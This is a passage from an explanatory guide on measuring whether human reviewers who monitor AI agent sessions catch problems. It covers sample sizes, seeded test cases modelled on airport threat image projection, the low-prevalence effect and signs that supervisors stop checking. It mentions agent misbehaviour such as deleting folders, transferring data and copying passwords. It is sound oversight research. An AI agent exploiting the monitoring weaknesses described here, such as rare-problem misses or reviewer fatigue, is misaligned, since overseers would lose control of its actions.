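With the panel, the desk makes 37 fewer mistakes, because it avoids 49 wrong stops but misses 12 more problems. Only 1% of sessions contain a problem, so the extra misses barely lower the overall percentage correct. Since d' stays the same, the reviewers are no better at telling problem sessions from normal ones and only need more evidence before they stop a session. With these costs, the panel makes the results worse because the 12 extra misses outweigh the 49 avoided wrong stops.

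A desk should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and use d' and the criterion to explain why they changed. It should also record how long each alert takes to read and how many problems are found per shift, because the panel may take too long to read.

To compare confidence with accuracy, the desk can ask reviewers to estimate how likely each session is to contain a problem. It then groups the alerts by estimate and finds the share of true alerts in each group. If reviewers give estimates near 90% but only 60% of those alerts are true, they are overconfident. A panel that moves their estimates closer to 0% or 100% without improving accuracy has made them more overconfident.

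### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the desk wants to detect a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, the number of true cases it needs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 true cases with the panel and 150 without it. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 60% to 65%, would require nearly 1,500 true cases in each condition.

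The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. If the desk randomises by reviewer, it has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of true cases per reviewer and r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. With 50 cases each and an r of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The test then needs about 520 true cases in each condition, or 11 reviewers with the panel and 11 without.

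Randomising by case largely removes this problem because it compares each reviewer with herself. But the panel may help one reviewer and hinder another, so a test on three people is weak evidence of how it would affect the people the desk hires next.

These figures also assume that the desk knows which alerts are true. If it can find out whether a session had a problem only by stopping it, it has to compare the number of problems found per alert, which is much less precise. It then needs about 3,060 alerts in each condition, of which about 426 are true. The invented desk would take 11 days to collect them, or almost six months if only 10 sessions a day contained a problem instead of 100.

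A desk could find out which ordinary alerts are true by having someone read them thoroughly. But only 14% are true, so finding 300 true ones would mean reading over 2,100. At ten minutes each, that would take about 360 hours. Reviewers would spend only 12.5 hours on 300 seeded problems at their usual speed, though someone would first have to prepare the cases.

### What airports have learned from projected threats

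Airports have used seeded cases for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how screeners learn at once whether they found or missed the projected threat. If they report a threat in a bag without a projected one, the system notifies them that none was projected, and someone inspects the bag.

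Many countries require threat image projection (TIP), both to keep screeners practised and to find those who need training. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether TIP scores are meaningful. The study covers about 1.2 million projected threats, which appeared in 2.9% of bags and were shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

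Buser and colleagues first measured reliability, meaning the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 threats.

The scores became less reliable over the four years because the average hit rate rose to around 90%, which left little room for good screeners to score higher than others. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. A desk should therefore replace its easiest seeded cases regularly. It should also avoid showing the same case first without the panel and later with it, because any improvement from recognising the case would look like a benefit of the panel.

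To see whether the scores also predict real performance, Buser and colleagues used 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle actual prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher TIP scores found more of these items, and the odds of finding one rose by nearly half for each standard deviation in the TIP score. But screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90% on seeded cases does not mean someone finds 90% of real problems. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

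Part of the difference may come from unrealistic images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners thought about a third of the projected images at one airport looked artificial. A forbidden command pasted into a harmless trace could look just as artificial if the agent's later steps didn't reflect it. Reusing past problem sessions with new names and dates is probably safer. The desk should also include some harmless seeded cases, so that recognising a case as seeded doesn't reveal the answer.

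Seeded cases should also appear throughout the shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which TIP scores fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

### People miss more problems when problems are rare

People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment to show this in visual search. People missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

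In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory, while the whole practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic.

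The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a desk that tests a panel in a training room, where half the cases are problems, should expect its reviewers to miss a larger share of problems at work.

Most of the effect seems to come from people using a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Rarity made people much less ready to report a target (g = −1.80) but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Some shift is sensible when problems are rare, and it is harmful only when it is larger than the consequences of a miss justify.

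For reviewers on the invented desk, 14% of cases are problems. That is a higher rate than in most of these experiments, so the effect on reviewers should be fairly modest. It is likely to be much stronger for people who audit the sessions the detector did not flag, because only about one in 470 of those contains a problem. Auditors therefore need seeded cases even more than reviewers do.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. A desk that gives reviewers feedback to help them weigh an aid should check that the feedback hasn't made them too strict.

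### Does seeding distort what it measures?

Seeding makes problems more common, so it may change how reviewers behave. This is a serious objection when many cases are seeded. Chen and Howe tested a scheme in which students searched images for simulated tumours. They added images that always contained a tumour, which raised the share of images with one from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the scheme produced more hits but also more false alarms than having two people read every image. They found no convincing gain in sensitivity and advised against a clinical trial.

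Seeding can also be useful for this reason. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 50 extra targets scattered among 250 ordinary searches helped people find more of the ordinary targets, with almost no increase in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, and feedback alone did not explain it.

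But the extra targets mainly helped people find other targets that looked similar. If a desk seeded only deleted folders, its reviewers might get better at noticing deletions but not data transfers. So the desk should seed each important type of problem and judge the panel on each type separately.

When the goal is measurement, problems should be seeded at a low rate. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. On the invented desk, five seeded problems a day would raise the share of true alerts from 13.9% to 14.7% and provide 300 cases in 60 working days. Each reviewer would see about 100 of them, enough for a first comparison but too few to justify penalties. Because both conditions contain the same share of seeded cases, any small change in reviewers' criterion should affect both about equally.

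Immediate feedback creates another risk. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no projected threat. The desk should tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases but not which ones, and it can hold back the answers until the end of the shift. Software also has to intercept any action on a seeded case. Evans and colleagues blocked their inserted mammograms from official reports and told radiologists that a case had been inserted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal result for it.

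### Keep measuring after launch

A panel that helped during the test may stop helping later, either because reviewers stop reading it or because the agents begin to cause problems it doesn't cover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several signs that people who supervise agents have stopped checking carefully. The table lists the ones a desk can record most easily.

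| Sign | Harmless explanation | Evidence that it indicates worse decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve as many sessions or more while reading time falls | Agents have improved, or reviewers know where to look | Indirect: people who missed defects in a coding experiment had worked faster |
| Optional fields go unopened, even when the stakes are high | The fields rarely contain anything useful | None yet; Mitchell and colleagues introduce this sign as a new proposal |
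| Reading time no longer rises with the difficulty of the case | Reviewers have learned to find the decisive step in long traces | No direct test on people who supervise agents |
| Reviewers miss more seeded problems | The seeded cases have become harder | TIP scores predicted the results of covert tests at one airport |

Only the last of these signs has had anything like validation, and that was with X-ray images. The others are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no data on how often those signs accompany worse decisions. Even for the code reviewers described earlier, nobody could establish that decisions had become worse.

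The signs are still a useful reason to look more closely, because software can collect them without interrupting anyone. The desk can estimate how hard an alert is from the time audit readers needed for similar cases. If reviewers once spent three times as long on hard alerts as on easy ones and now spend the same time on both, the desk should compare their results on hard seeded cases before and after the change. If they find as many as before, they have probably become more efficient. If they find fewer, a break, a change of task or more training may help.

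Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure. A reviewer who knows her manager checks reading times can simply leave alerts open longer. The desk should keep these figures out of performance reviews and use them to decide when to test the panel again.

### Remove one item and see whether decisions change

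After launch, a desk can also test each item on the screen by hiding it for a small random share of alerts. If decisions stay the same, the item is probably taking time to read without helping.

Suppose the invented desk hides the permissions panel on 5% of alerts, or about 29 a day. Reviewers currently stop 28% of flagged sessions. To detect a change of five percentage points in that share, the desk would need about 670 alerts without the panel, which would take 23 working days to collect.

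Added information can change individual decisions while the overall share of each decision barely moves, because the changes can cancel out. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the risk assessment and 25.6% with it. Yet the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the assessment and 75.5% with it. The assessment changed which people received cash bail, but it did not make the decisions more accurate.

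The desk should therefore record what the hidden panel would have shown, and compare decisions separately for listed and unlisted actions. If reviewers stop more sessions with unlisted actions when they can see the panel, they are using it. The desk can use seeded cases to determine whether they are right to stop those sessions.

A useful item can fail this test because it duplicates another or because it rarely matters. If two items duplicate each other, reviewers can rely on one when the other is missing, so the desk could test each separately, remove both, and lose the information. The desk should remove one and then test the other again. A warning that an agent has copied a password might change only one decision in a thousand and still be worth its space, but 670 ordinary alerts would probably not include a case where it mattered. The desk should test such an item on seeded cases in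 which it is decisive.
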